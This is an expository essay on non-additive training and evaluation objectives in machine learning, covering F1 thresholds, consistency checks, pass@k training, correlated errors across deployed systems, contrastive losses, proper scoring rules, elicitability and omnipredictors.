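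Mao and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method, which tries a grid of values for $t$, on pairs of classes from three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, F1 was 0.900 with ordinary training, 0.904 with a tuned threshold, 0.919 with a method based on earlier work by Puthiya Parambath and colleagues, and 0.936 with the new method. On the other two datasets, the new method beat the earlier one by 0.006 and 0.003, about the size of the standard deviations over five runs. Mao and colleagues say they still need to test the method on more imbalanced data.

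*Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Multi-Label Learning* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) extends the approach to inputs with several labels and avoids training a separate network for every weighting of the errors. The program keeps a running average $\lambda$ of the score on recent batches and weights each miss by $2-\lambda$ and each false alarm by $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.7$, for example, a miss has weight 1.3 and a false alarm 0.7. Each training pass took about as long as with the standard loss.

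They claim that the theory also covers scores averaged over instances, where each photograph gets its own F1 across its labels. Their derivation replaces each count in the formula with its expected value, which turns the instance average into micro-F1, a different score. If a classifier finds the only label of one photograph and misses all nine labels of another, the instance average is 0.5 and micro-F1 is 0.18. Puthiya Parambath and colleagues had already excluded the instance average from their reduction for this reason. The instance average is already additive across photographs, with one loss for each, so it doesn't need the reduction.

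The new method improved micro-F1 more when the program trained only a final linear layer than when it trained the whole network. On the MS-COCO photographs, it scored 0.668 with the linear layer, compared with 0.643 for thresholding. With the whole network, it scored 0.701 and thresholding scored 0.697, a difference of about one standard deviation. On Reuters news articles, its advantage was 0.024 with the linear layer and 0.011 with the whole network. This agrees with the theory, since a restricted model often can't represent the probabilities that make thresholding optimal.

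## Judgements about combinations of outputs

F1 depends on how many misses and false alarms a classifier makes, but not on which inputs it gets wrong. Other judgements depend on which errors occur together. For example, they may depend on whether two answers contradict each other, whether four attempts at a problem all fail, or whether several companies' programs reject the same person. Two systems with the same average loss can differ widely in these respects.

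### Contradictory answers

Suppose a developer asks two models 100 yes-or-no questions and the reversal of each, such as "Will the bridge open by June?" and "Will the bridge still be closed after June?" Each model gets 20 of the 200 answers wrong, so both are right 90 per cent of the time. Model A gets exactly one answer wrong in each of 20 pairs, so it contradicts itself 20 times. Model B gets both answers wrong in 10 pairs and never contradicts itself.

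Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The pair contains a contradiction when

$$e_1 + e_2 - 2e_1e_2 = 1.$$

The product makes this measure non-additive. A wrong second answer creates a contradiction if the first answer is right and removes one if the first is wrong. A developer who minimised contradictions alone would therefore sometimes reward a model for making another error. Adding $c$ times this measure to the number of errors gives a pair with one error a loss of $1+c$ and a pair with two errors a loss of 2. Model A's total is then $20(1+c)$ and B's is 20, so B ranks first for any positive $c$. But if $c$ is greater than 1, a second error in a pair still lowers the loss.

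Whether B should rank first depends on how people use the model. The cross-examining lawyer in Weary Travelers would distrust A. But a user who asks every question both ways would learn that A is wrong somewhere in 20 pairs, and would find none of B's errors.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses contradictions in this way to find errors in tasks where nobody knows the right answer. If several inputs are related in a known way, the right answers must be related too, and a model that violates the relation is wrong on at least one input. For example, rotating or mirroring a chess position without pawns or castling cannot change who is winning. Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human, scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In 0.09 per cent of 200,000 such positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed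 its score by more than 0.5.

GPT-4's forecasts were much less consistent. In 10.9 per cent of 175 pairs, the probabilities it gave to an event and its negation added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. Its forecasts violated Bayes' rule, which relates conditional probabilities to each other, by more than the researchers' threshold in 58.8 per cent of 51 cases.

High accuracy on one wording does not guarantee consistency. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini both answered 98.9 per cent of the original questions correctly. GPT-5.4 was consistent across all versions of a question in 86.6 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in only 60.3 per cent. An average over all the versions would reflect part of this difference, because a model that contradicts its correct answer to the original makes an error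 on the new wording. But the average would not show whether the errors were spread over many questions or concentrated in a few.

Some contradictions are worse than others. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure a contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives probability $p$ to an event and $q$ to its negation, the measure is

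$$V(p,q) = -2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

If $p$ is the forecast probability that an event will happen and $q$ is the forecast probability that it won't, the inconsistency score is zero when $p+q=1$. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.010, which the researchers count as a failure. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to 0.1 away from 1, but they score about 0.057, because a small change in probability matters more near 0 or 1. OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58 per cent of the negation checks on questions from forecasting websites.

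Paleka and colleagues hoped that such checks could replace waiting a long time for the outcomes. On the website questions, violations of the rule for conditional probabilities correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts. For violations of the negation rule, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on questions generated from news articles. A forecaster that always gives a probability of 50 per cent passes the negation and paraphrase checks, although its forecasts contain no information about the outcomes.

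Fixing one kind of contradiction may leave others in place. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large negation violations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but large paraphrase violations rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove the trader's profit on selected checks. This made the forecasts more consistent on those checks, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

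### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a model to be consistent. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) writes the general objective as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\bigl[d\bigl(f(x,\tau_1),\,f(x,\tau_2)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two ways of presenting the input $x$ or sampling a response, $f$ is the model's output or internal state, and $d$ is a distance. The formula contains no right answer, so a model that gives the same wrong answer both times has a loss of zero.

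The methods differ in what they compare. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes earlier methods that compare output probabilities or internal activations for a clean prompt and an altered one, and adds a method that compares attention weights. *Self-CTRL* (2026) compares a model's behaviour with its stated rule for that behaviour. If the stated rule is to refuse a request and the model complies, training can change either the behaviour or the rule, and consistency alone does not determine which should change.

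*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) describes models that judge scenarios against rules and were trained to make their verdict on a whole set of rules agree with their verdicts on the individual rules. Qwen3-8B became much more consistent, but through a shortcut, since after training it almost always answered yes when asked about the whole set. Gemma-4-31B, trained the same way, did not do this.

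Weary Travelers mentions loss terms in computer vision that compare pairs of examples, and calls them "a bit milquetoast" because training still relies mostly on an additive loss. The constant forecaster and Qwen3-8B show why a developer needs that additive loss. Without a term for accuracy, the easiest way for a model to avoid contradictions can be to give the same answer to everything.

### Several attempts at the same problem

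Suppose two models try to solve mathematics problems. Model C always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the others. Model D solves each problem with probability 0.5 on every attempt. Both have an average success rate of 0.5 on a single attempt. With four attempts per problem, C still solves half of the problems, while D solves each with probability $1-0.5^4 = 0.9375$.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Pass@k is a sensible criterion when somebody can easily recognise a success, for instance by running tests on a program. A patient who asks a medical question once and cannot check the answer needs a high pass@1 instead. If a single harmful response is enough to cause damage, the worst of the $k$ responses matters more than the best.

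Training on pass@k gives more weight to difficult problems. A small increase in a problem's success rate $p$ raises its pass@k by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times as much. At $k=10$, this factor is 3.9 for a problem with $p=0.10$ and about 0.0000002 for one with $p=0.86$. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) constructs an example with these two success rates in which changes to the model that raise the success rate on the hard problem lower it on the easy one. In this example, a training step on pass@10 raises pass@10 but lowers pass@1.

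A program cannot observe $p$, so it has to estimate pass@k from a sample of attempts. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, draw $n$ attempts at a problem, where $n$ is at least $k$. If $c$ of them are correct, the share of all sets of $k$ attempts that contain a success is

$$\rho(n,c,k) = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With two successes in eight attempts and $k=4$, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four attempts contain no success, so the estimate is 55/70, or 0.79. This method is correct on average. Using the observed success rate of 2/8 as $p$ would give 0.68, and that method is too low on average.

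For training, Walder and Karkhanis give each correct attempt a weight of $k/n$ and each incorrect attempt a weight of $k/n$ times $\rho(n-1,c,k-1)$, the share of sets of $k-1$ other attempts that contain a success. An incorrect attempt's weight therefore depends on how the other attempts turned out. With eight attempts and $k=4$, a correct attempt has a weight of 0.5. An incorrect one has a weight of 0.21 if one of the eight is correct, 0.36 if two are and 0.5 if five are. With five correct, training no longer favours correct attempts, because any four of the eight include a success.

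They tested this on the MATH benchmark with two open models. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within one, eight and sixteen attempts.

| Model | Objective in training | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | pass@1 | 22.2 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | pass@8 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | pass@1 | 51.2 | 55.4 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | pass@8 | 48.6 | 59.0 | 61.9 |

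Training on pass@8 lowered single-attempt accuracy by 1.6 points for Gemma and 2.5 for Llama, and raised the share of problems solved within sixteen attempts by 5 to 6 points. The reported uncertainties are between 0.5 and 0.9 points. Llama trained on pass@1 resembles model C. It solved only 57 per cent of problems within sixteen attempts, but would have solved nearly all of them if each attempt had a 0.51 probability of success on every problem. Walder and Karkhanis also changed $k$ during training, and report that this improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

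When attempts have graded scores, the corresponding measure is the expected highest score among $k$ attempts. Its estimate is a rank-weighted average like those used for severe losses, but with most of the weight on the best results. With eight attempts and $k=4$, the best attempt gets half of the weight and the three worst get none. Training to maximise this measure can be unstable, and *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes an estimator that centres the training signal on zero to reduce the instability.

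None of these measures requires the successful attempts to differ. If a writer asks for four story ideas and gets the same good idea four times, that counts as a success under pass@4, even though the writer wanted four different ideas. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore scores a whole set of attempts for both success and diversity. All the attempts in a set get the same credit, which makes it harder to tell during training which of them helped.

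### Errors that fall on the same person

Suppose ten companies each use a different program to screen the same ten qualified applicants. Each program wrongly rejects one applicant, so its error rate is 10 per cent. If each program rejects a different person, every applicant passes nine screenings, but if they all reject the same person, that applicant passes none.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure such cases by the systemic failure rate, the share of people whom every system fails:

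$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} F_{1j}F_{2j}\cdots F_{kj},$$

where $F_{ij}$ is 1 if system $i$ fails person $j$ and 0 otherwise. It is 0 when the ten errors fall on different applicants and 0.1 when they fall on one. The researchers compare $S$ with the product of the systems' error rates, which is its expected value if the errors are independent. In their experiments, systems trained on the same data usually had more systemic failures than systems trained on separate samples, even though the error rates were nearly identical. Building the systems on the same pretrained model had mixed effects.

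Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined commercial systems for recognising spoken commands, facial emotions and the sentiment of texts. On each of eleven datasets, all three systems tested failed together more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. On one sentiment dataset, the three systems had error rates of 11.0, 15.1 and 18.1 per cent. With independent errors, they would all have failed on 0.3 per cent of the texts, but they all failed on 6.5 per cent.

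Better average performance did little for the people whom every system failed. Amazon's system reduced its error rate on that dataset by 2.5 percentage points in a year, but none of its 303 improvements was on a text that both competitors got wrong. Across all the cases where a system improved, the texts, images and recordings that both competitors got wrong made up 27 per cent of the possible improvements but only 10 per cent of the actual ones.

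A single company could try to reduce systemic failures with a reweighted average. If the other systems stay the same, the product in $S$ equals the company's own error for each person whom all the other systems fail, and 0 for everyone else. The company would therefore put all the weight on the people whom the others fail. But it usually doesn't know its competitors' errors, and the right weights would change whenever a competitor updated its system.

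In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) measured the problem using records of 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers that all used screening programs from one vendor, pymetrics. The programs recommended against an average of 41.8 per cent of applications. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent got ten negative recommendations. The figure would have been about 0.02 per cent if each application had an independent 41.8 per cent chance of rejection. This comparison is rough because applicants and positions differ, but the researchers' simulation also found a large effect. Applicants would need to apply for 25 positions to bring the rate of complete rejection below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

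Language models from different companies also make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Buying models from three companies may therefore protect a customer against errors much less than three independent opinions would.

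### Disputes about shared failure

How much shared failure counts as excess depends on the baseline. Suppose half of all cases are easy and no system fails on them, while on the other half each system fails independently with probability 0.4. Each system then has an error rate of 20 per cent. If failures were independent across all cases, two systems would fail together in 4 per cent of them, but they fail together in 8 per cent because some cases are harder. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reports that estimates of excess agreement can almost disappear when the analyst chooses a different baseline or a different set of models and questions.

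Toups and colleagues chose independence as the baseline because what counts as a hard case depends on who is judging it. They sampled images that all the systems had misclassified and found them no harder to label than other images. The choice of baseline affects how much of the shared failure one attributes to similar systems, but it does not change the systemic failure rate or help a person whom no voice assistant understands.

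A different objection is that if the number of jobs is fixed, hiring someone whom every company had rejected leaves someone else without a job. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that, without evidence, we should not expect a greater variety of algorithms to reduce unemployment substantially.

The simulations by Kim and colleagues support both sides of this dispute. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent under purely random selection. But when each firm had one job to fill, the applicants who got jobs were hired by firms they liked better if all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from. The objection is weaker in medical diagnosis, where diagnosing one patient correctly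 does not usually prevent another from being diagnosed correctly.

### The pair, the set or the person as the unit

A defender of additive losses can reply that these judgements only need larger examples, each containing several outputs. The number of contradictions is a sum over pairs of questions. *POPE* (2026) computes pass@k for each problem and averages it over problems. The rate of systemic failure is an average over people. In each case, the objective multiplies errors only within a single pair, problem or person, then sums or averages the results.

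Separability must then hold between units rather than single outputs, and it can fail if the units are too small. Suppose three systems, X, Y and Z, each judge the same four people. The table shows two possible patterns of failure.

| Person | Systems that fail, pattern 1 | Systems that fail, pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y and Z | X and Y |
| 2 | X | X and Z |
| 3 | Y | Y and Z |
| 4 | Z | none |

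In both patterns, each of the three systems fails two people, and any two systems fail exactly one person together. An objective that adds up each system's errors and the errors shared by each pair therefore gives both patterns the same score. But in the first pattern one person has no system that works, while in the second everybody has at least one. To distinguish the patterns, the unit that the loss scores has to contain all three systems' judgements about a person.

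In the extreme case, the whole dataset counts as one example. Every numerical objective is then a sum with a single term, so requiring an objective to be additive rules nothing out. The reply is therefore informative only if an example is defined as something smaller than the dataset.

Scoring answers in larger groups leaves fewer independent observations. With 10,000 independent answers, the 95 per cent bound on the gap between measured and expected loss is 0.014. If the developer groups the answers into 2,500 sets of four, the bound rises to 0.027. If all the answers form one set, the bound is 1.36, which is useless because the gap can never be more than 1.

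When any two examples can form a pair, the developer can use each example in many pairs. The 10,000 examples form about 50 million pairs, but the pairs overlap, so the standard bound for averages over them is only as tight as it would be for 5,000 independent pairs.

Correlated errors reduce the number of independent observations in a similar way. If $N$ forecasters' errors have equal variance and pairwise correlation $\rho$, their average is as precise as that of $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.679 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2 per cent of the time.

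Larger units also take more computation. There are about 167 billion ways to choose three examples from 10,000, so a program has to sample them at random. The gradient is still correct on average if each sample contains a complete unit, but may not be otherwise. For example, Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists with fewer than $k$ attempts, so training on pass@16 with unbiased estimates takes at least sixteen attempts at every problem.

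The statistical guarantee covers only new units of the same kind. The forecasting experiments showed that a low rate of contradictions between questions and their negations does not guarantee a low rate between paraphrases. A measured rate of systemic failure applies to one group of systems and may no longer hold after one company updates its model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies the theoretical limits on controlling the joint errors of individually accurate predictors.

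### Contrastive training on batches

Developers already train widely used models on objectives that are not additive over examples. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with captions by contrastive training. The program takes a batch of $N$ images with their captions, and the model gives a score $s_{ij}$ to image $i$ with caption $j$. The loss for image $i$ is

$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}}}.$$

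The loss is small if the image's own caption scores much higher than the other captions in the batch. A second loss compares each caption's own image with the other images in the same way.

An image's loss therefore depends on the other examples in the batch. Suppose $e^{s_{ij}}$ is 20 for an image's own caption and 1 for each of the others. With one other caption, the loss is $\log(21/20)$, or about 0.05. With 100 others, it is $\log(120/20)$, or about 1.79, even though the image's score with its own caption is the same.

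If the program draws its batches at random, the objective is additive again with the batch as the unit, and the usual training method works. But the batch size becomes part of the objective. With an ordinary average loss, a developer whose computer cannot hold 1,000 examples at once can process ten batches of 100 and average the gradients, which gives the same training step. With a contrastive loss, ten batches of 100 include 100,000 comparisons between an image and a caption, while one batch of 1,000 includes a million. With the smaller batches, the model is trained to pick the right caption from 100 instead of 1,000.

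The objective also contains a judgement about which answers are wrong. It treats every caption from another image as a mismatch, even if two photographs both show a dog on a beach and either caption would fit both. This happens more often in larger batches. A developer who wants the model to tell photographs apart may accept the penalty on captions that fit, but one who wants to know whether a caption is true of a photograph would have to remove such pairs or label them as correct.

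## Predicting with an average loss and judging afterwards

The objectives so far build the value judgement into training, but a developer can also leave it out. The model then learns the probability of each outcome from an ordinary average loss, and whoever acts on its predictions decides how much each outcome matters. This is the strongest defence of average losses, because the loss only has to capture how likely each outcome is.

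Separating prediction from judgement also has a practical advantage, because a developer who trains a model on one set of losses may have to retrain it for every other. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) considers a model that predicts whether a person has an infectious disease. The loss from a wrong prediction is different for letting that person go for a walk and for letting them work in a nursing home, and future treatments may bring losses that nobody can foresee today.

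### Why log loss gives probabilities

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose that, for a given input, outcome $j$ has true probability $p_j$ and the model reports $q_j$. The expected log loss is $-\sum_j p_j\log q_j$. Compared with reporting the true probabilities, the excess is

$$\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{q_j} = -\sum_j p_j\log\frac{q_j}{p_j} \ge -\sum_j p_j\left(\frac{q_j}{p_j}-1\right) = 1-\sum_j q_j \ge 0,$$

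where the sums run over outcomes that can occur. The first inequality holds because $\log z$ is never more than $z-1$, and equals it only at $z=1$. The excess is therefore zero only if the model reports the true probabilities. This is true for each input separately, so the true conditional distribution also minimises the average over all inputs.

Statisticians call a loss proper if reporting the true probabilities minimises its expected value. The squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (0 or 1) is proper, but the absolute difference is not. If a person has a 3 per cent chance of being infected, reporting 0 gives an expected absolute error of 0.03, which is lower than the 0.058 from reporting the correct probability.

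### One prediction and two decisions

Suppose a model correctly gives someone a 3 per cent probability of being infected. Staying at home while healthy costs 1 unit. Going for a walk while infected costs 9 units, and working in a nursing home while infected costs 49. Let $p$ be the probability of infection and $c$ the cost of going out infected. Staying at home is better when

$$pc > 1-p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

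The threshold is 10 per cent for the walk and 2 per cent for the nursing home, so this person should go for the walk but not to work. A classifier trained on the costs of the walk would output only "go", which doesn't help with the decision about work.

A user can judge actions by something other than expected loss. Given the predicted distribution of outcomes for each action, they could choose the action with the lowest CVaR, or reject any action with more than a 1 per cent chance of disaster. Such rules can violate the independence axiom, even though the predictor was trained by minimising an average loss.

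However, when models are imperfect, the one with the lower average log loss can lead to worse decisions. Suppose everyone's true probability of infection is 3 per cent, model U predicts 1.5 per cent and model V predicts 6 per cent. U has the lower expected log loss, at 0.0059 above the minimum compared with 0.0097 for V. But acting on U's predictions means sending everyone to work in the nursing home, when the right decision, which V's predictions lead to, is to keep them at home. The defence guarantees the best decisions only if training finds the true probabilities, or comes close enough for the decision at hand.

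### Which single numbers a model can learn to report

Many models report one number instead of a distribution, and the loss determines which number is best. In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, an outcome is 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0.8 and 1. The best prediction under squared error is the mean, 0.54 (the paper gives 0.45, but $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$), and under absolute error it is the median, about 0.83. A user who has only one of these numbers can't work out the other.

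A property of a distribution, such as its mean, is elicitable if, for some loss, it is always the unique report with the lowest expected loss. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (Frongillo and Kash, 2018) presents a test that it credits to Kent Osband. If an elicitable property has the same value under two distributions, it must also have that value under any mixture of them. This means its level sets, the sets of distributions that share a value, are convex.

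To prove this, let $\bar L(r,P)$ be the expected loss of reporting $r$ when the outcome has distribution $P$. Expected loss is linear in the probabilities, so for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$\bar L(r,\,\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q) = \lambda\bar L(r,P)+(1-\lambda)\bar L(r,Q).$$

If $r$ is the best report under both $P$ and $Q$, any other report makes both terms on the right larger, so $r$ is also the best report under the mixture.

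The mean passes this test, because any mixture of two distributions with a mean of 3 also has a mean of 3. Quantiles pass too, because if 95 per cent of the outcomes lie below 20 under each of two distributions, the same is true under any mixture of them.

No loss can make the variance the best single report for every distribution, because mixing two distributions with the same variance can produce a different variance. An outcome that is certain to be 0 has a variance of 0, as does one that is certain to be 1, but an even mixture of the two has a variance of 0.25.

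CVaR fails as well. For example, the average over the worst half of outcomes is 2 for a loss that is always 2, and also 2 for a loss that is 4 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. In an even mixture of the two, the loss is 4 with probability 1/8, 2 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so the average over the worst half is 2.5.

A property must have convex level sets for a loss to elicit it, but this condition is not sufficient. Frongillo and Kash note that the mode has convex level sets, yet no loss elicits it for rich enough families of continuous distributions.

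### How many reports a property needs

A model can still estimate the variance by predicting two numbers, the mean of the outcome and the mean of its square. Both are elicitable, and subtracting the square of the first from the second gives the variance.

CVaR also takes two reports, although it isn't obvious which loss to use. Frongillo and Kash had conjectured in 2015 that a pair of reports could include a property that isn't elicitable on its own only if the pair, like the mean and variance, was a rewriting of elicitable properties. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2015) disproved this by showing that, under mild conditions, CVaR is elicitable together with the quantile where its tail begins.

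Frongillo and Kash later generalised the construction. The minimum formula for CVaR uses the quantity $M_t(y) = t+\max(y-t,0)/\alpha$, whose expected value is lowest, and equal to CVaR, when $t$ is the quantile. One loss for the pair $(r,t)$ is

$$S(r,t;y) = e^{-r}\bigl(M_t(y)-r-1\bigr).$$

For a fixed $t$, let $m$ be the expected value of $M_t$. Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero shows that the best report is $r=m$, which gives an expected loss of $-e^{-m}$. This is lowest when $m$ is as small as possible, so the best $t$ is the quantile and the best $r$ is CVaR. This loss trains a model to predict a separate quantile and CVaR for each input, unlike the objective that trains one threshold for a whole dataset.

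The elicitation complexity of a property is the smallest number of elicitable reports from which one can compute it. Frongillo and Kash restrict the kinds of report allowed, because otherwise the digits of a single number could encode a whole distribution. The counts below hold under their conditions.

| Property | Elicitable on its own | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, or one quantile | Yes | 1 |
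| Square of a mean that can have either sign | No | 1 |
| Variance | No | 2 |
| CVaR | No | 2 |
| Weighted average of $k$ different CVaRs | No | $k+1$ |
| Entropy of a distribution over $n$ outcomes ($n \ge 2$) | No | $n-1$ |

The square of the mean needs only one report because the user can square the reported mean. When there are $n$ outcomes, $n-1$ reports are enough to give every probability, so no property needs more than that. Entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is, needs all $n-1$.

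The counts assume that each loss is calculated from one outcome. If the developer can observe two independent outcomes for the same input, half the squared difference between them has an expected value equal to the variance, so one report is enough to estimate the variance. In medicine, the developer usually can't do this because each patient has only one medical history.

### One predictor for many losses

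Finding the true probabilities is impossible in general with limited data and computation. Gopalan and colleagues therefore ask for less. They compare a predictor $f$ with a set $C$ of simpler decision rules, such as linear ones. It is an omnipredictor for a set of losses if, for each loss $\ell$ in the set, some function $k_\ell$ turns its predictions into actions with

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(y,k_\ell(f(x)))\bigr] \le \min_{c\in C}\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(y,c(x))\bigr]+\delta.$$

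The user chooses the loss after training and doesn't need to see the data again. The function $k_\ell$ is essentially the one that would be best if the predictions were true probabilities. The same predictor then does almost as well on each loss as the best rule in $C$ for that loss.

An ordinary linear model can't do this. Suppose each input consists of two numbers between 0.1 and 1, and the probability of a positive outcome is $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$. The boundary between the two actions is $x_1=x_2$ at a threshold of one half and $x_2=4x_1$ at a threshold of one fifth. The slope of the best boundary therefore changes with the costs, but recalibrating the output of a single linear model can only shift its boundary without changing its slope.

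Gopalan and colleagues build an omnipredictor by dividing the inputs into cells and predicting the share of positive outcomes in each cell. They refine the cells until the covariance between each rule in $C$ and the outcome within a cell is small on average. This condition is a form of multicalibration, which comes from research on fairness and originally required predicted probabilities to be right within many overlapping groups of people.

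*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) explains why such a condition works by comparing real outcomes with artificial ones drawn from the predicted probabilities. If the predictions are calibrated, actions based on them have the same expected loss on both kinds of outcome. If no rule in $C$ can detect a pattern in the prediction errors, each of those rules also has the same expected loss on both. On artificial outcomes the predictions are the true probabilities, so acting on them is at least as good as following any rule in $C$, and this must then hold for real outcomes too.

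For convex losses, Gopalan and colleagues prove that the gap $\delta$ is at most $2\alpha B$, plus a small term for some losses. Here $\alpha$ is the limit on the average covariance and $B$ is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the action. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the gap is at most 0.018 for the walk ($B=9$) and 0.098 for the nursing home ($B=49$).

An omnipredictor's probabilities may still be wrong. Suppose half of all inputs are certain to be positive and half are certain to be negative, and $C$ contains only rules that take the same action for everyone. A predictor that reports 0.9 for the positives and 0 for the negatives is an omnipredictor, because treating a certain positive as 90 per cent likely is never worse than treating it as 50 per cent likely. Its average prediction is 0.45, but the true average is 0.5. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) proves that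 an omnipredictor need not get even the average prediction right.

A richer set $C$ makes the guarantee stronger but learning harder. According to *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025), omniprediction with no restriction on the competing rules is equivalent to estimating the true probabilities, and the error can shrink very slowly as data accumulate. A modest guarantee can be easy to achieve. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that Pool Adjacent Violators, a recalibration method from 1955, competes with every rule that applies an increasing function to the model's original score.

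### Constraints and non-additive objectives

The 2021 result covers convex losses, and Gopalan and colleagues show that their condition isn't always enough for non-convex ones. Newer algorithms handle any finite list of bounded losses. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) bounds their total excess loss over $T$ decisions at roughly $\sqrt{T\log(NK)}$ for $N$ competing rules and $K$ losses. With 1,000 rules, 1,000 losses between 0 and 1, and a million decisions, that is about 0.004 per decision, ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors.

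Other work extends the range of outcomes, groups and losses. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) covers predictions with more than two classes. *Panprediction* (2025) studies how one predictor can serve many losses and many groups. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) covers losses that are not linear in the outcome. These can represent users who avoid risk, but they are still added up across decisions.

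Constraints link decisions to each other. Suppose the nursing home can keep at most 5 per cent of its staff at home. Whether one nurse should stay at home then depends on how many colleagues are more likely to be infected. If the nursing home knows the true probabilities, it can rank its staff by probability of infection and keep the highest 5 per cent at home, leaving out anyone below the 2 per cent threshold.

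Imperfect predictions need an extra guarantee, because a constraint can apply to groups on which the predictor makes different errors. *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to problems with constraints. *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (2025) describes the early results as focused on group fairness in yes-or-no classification. It extends them to cases that arrive one at a time, with many possible actions and constraints that apply over the long run.

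These results allow a limit on the whole set of decisions, but the objective is still a sum of losses. The F-measure is not such a sum. For it, Gopalan and colleagues cite earlier proofs that learning probabilities and then choosing a threshold gives the best classifier among those that apply a threshold to a model from the chosen family. They also describe a method for losses on a whole population, but the developer has to fix the loss before training.

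### Limited models and rare groups

A model that can't represent the true probabilities must make errors, and minimising an average loss tends to put them on rare cases. Suppose 99 per cent of people have a 1 per cent chance of infection, and the other 1 per cent have a 30 per cent chance. A model too simple to tell the two groups apart minimises log loss by predicting the overall rate, 1.29 per cent, for everyone. This is below the nursing home's 2 per cent threshold, so even the people at high risk go to work. The harm of each kind of mistake is considered only after training, when the predictions no longer distinguish the people at high risk from everyone else.

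The developer can respond by giving high-risk people more weight in training. As with a network that performs several tasks, these weights matter only if the model is too limited to get every input right. (Giving more weight to infected people would be different, because it would raise the reported probabilities.) But to choose these weights, the developer must know roughly which inputs will matter to users, so training again involves part of the value judgement.

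Multicalibration can also force the model to separate the two groups, if the developer sets $\alpha$ low enough. When everyone is in one cell, the covariance between belonging to the high-risk group and being infected is 0.0029, so a developer who set $\alpha$ to 0.01 would accept the single cell, even though keeping only the high-risk group at home would lower the average cost from 0.63 to 0.49.

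### Small errors and extreme costs

Suppose an action has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a loss of a million, and a safe alternative always causes a loss of 10. The action's expected loss is 100, so the alternative is better. If a model estimates the chance at one in a million, the action's expected loss appears to be only 1. A user who trusts the model will take the action and lose 90 more on average than with the alternative. But the model's mistake raises its expected log loss by only 0.00036, which is easy to miss among its other errors.

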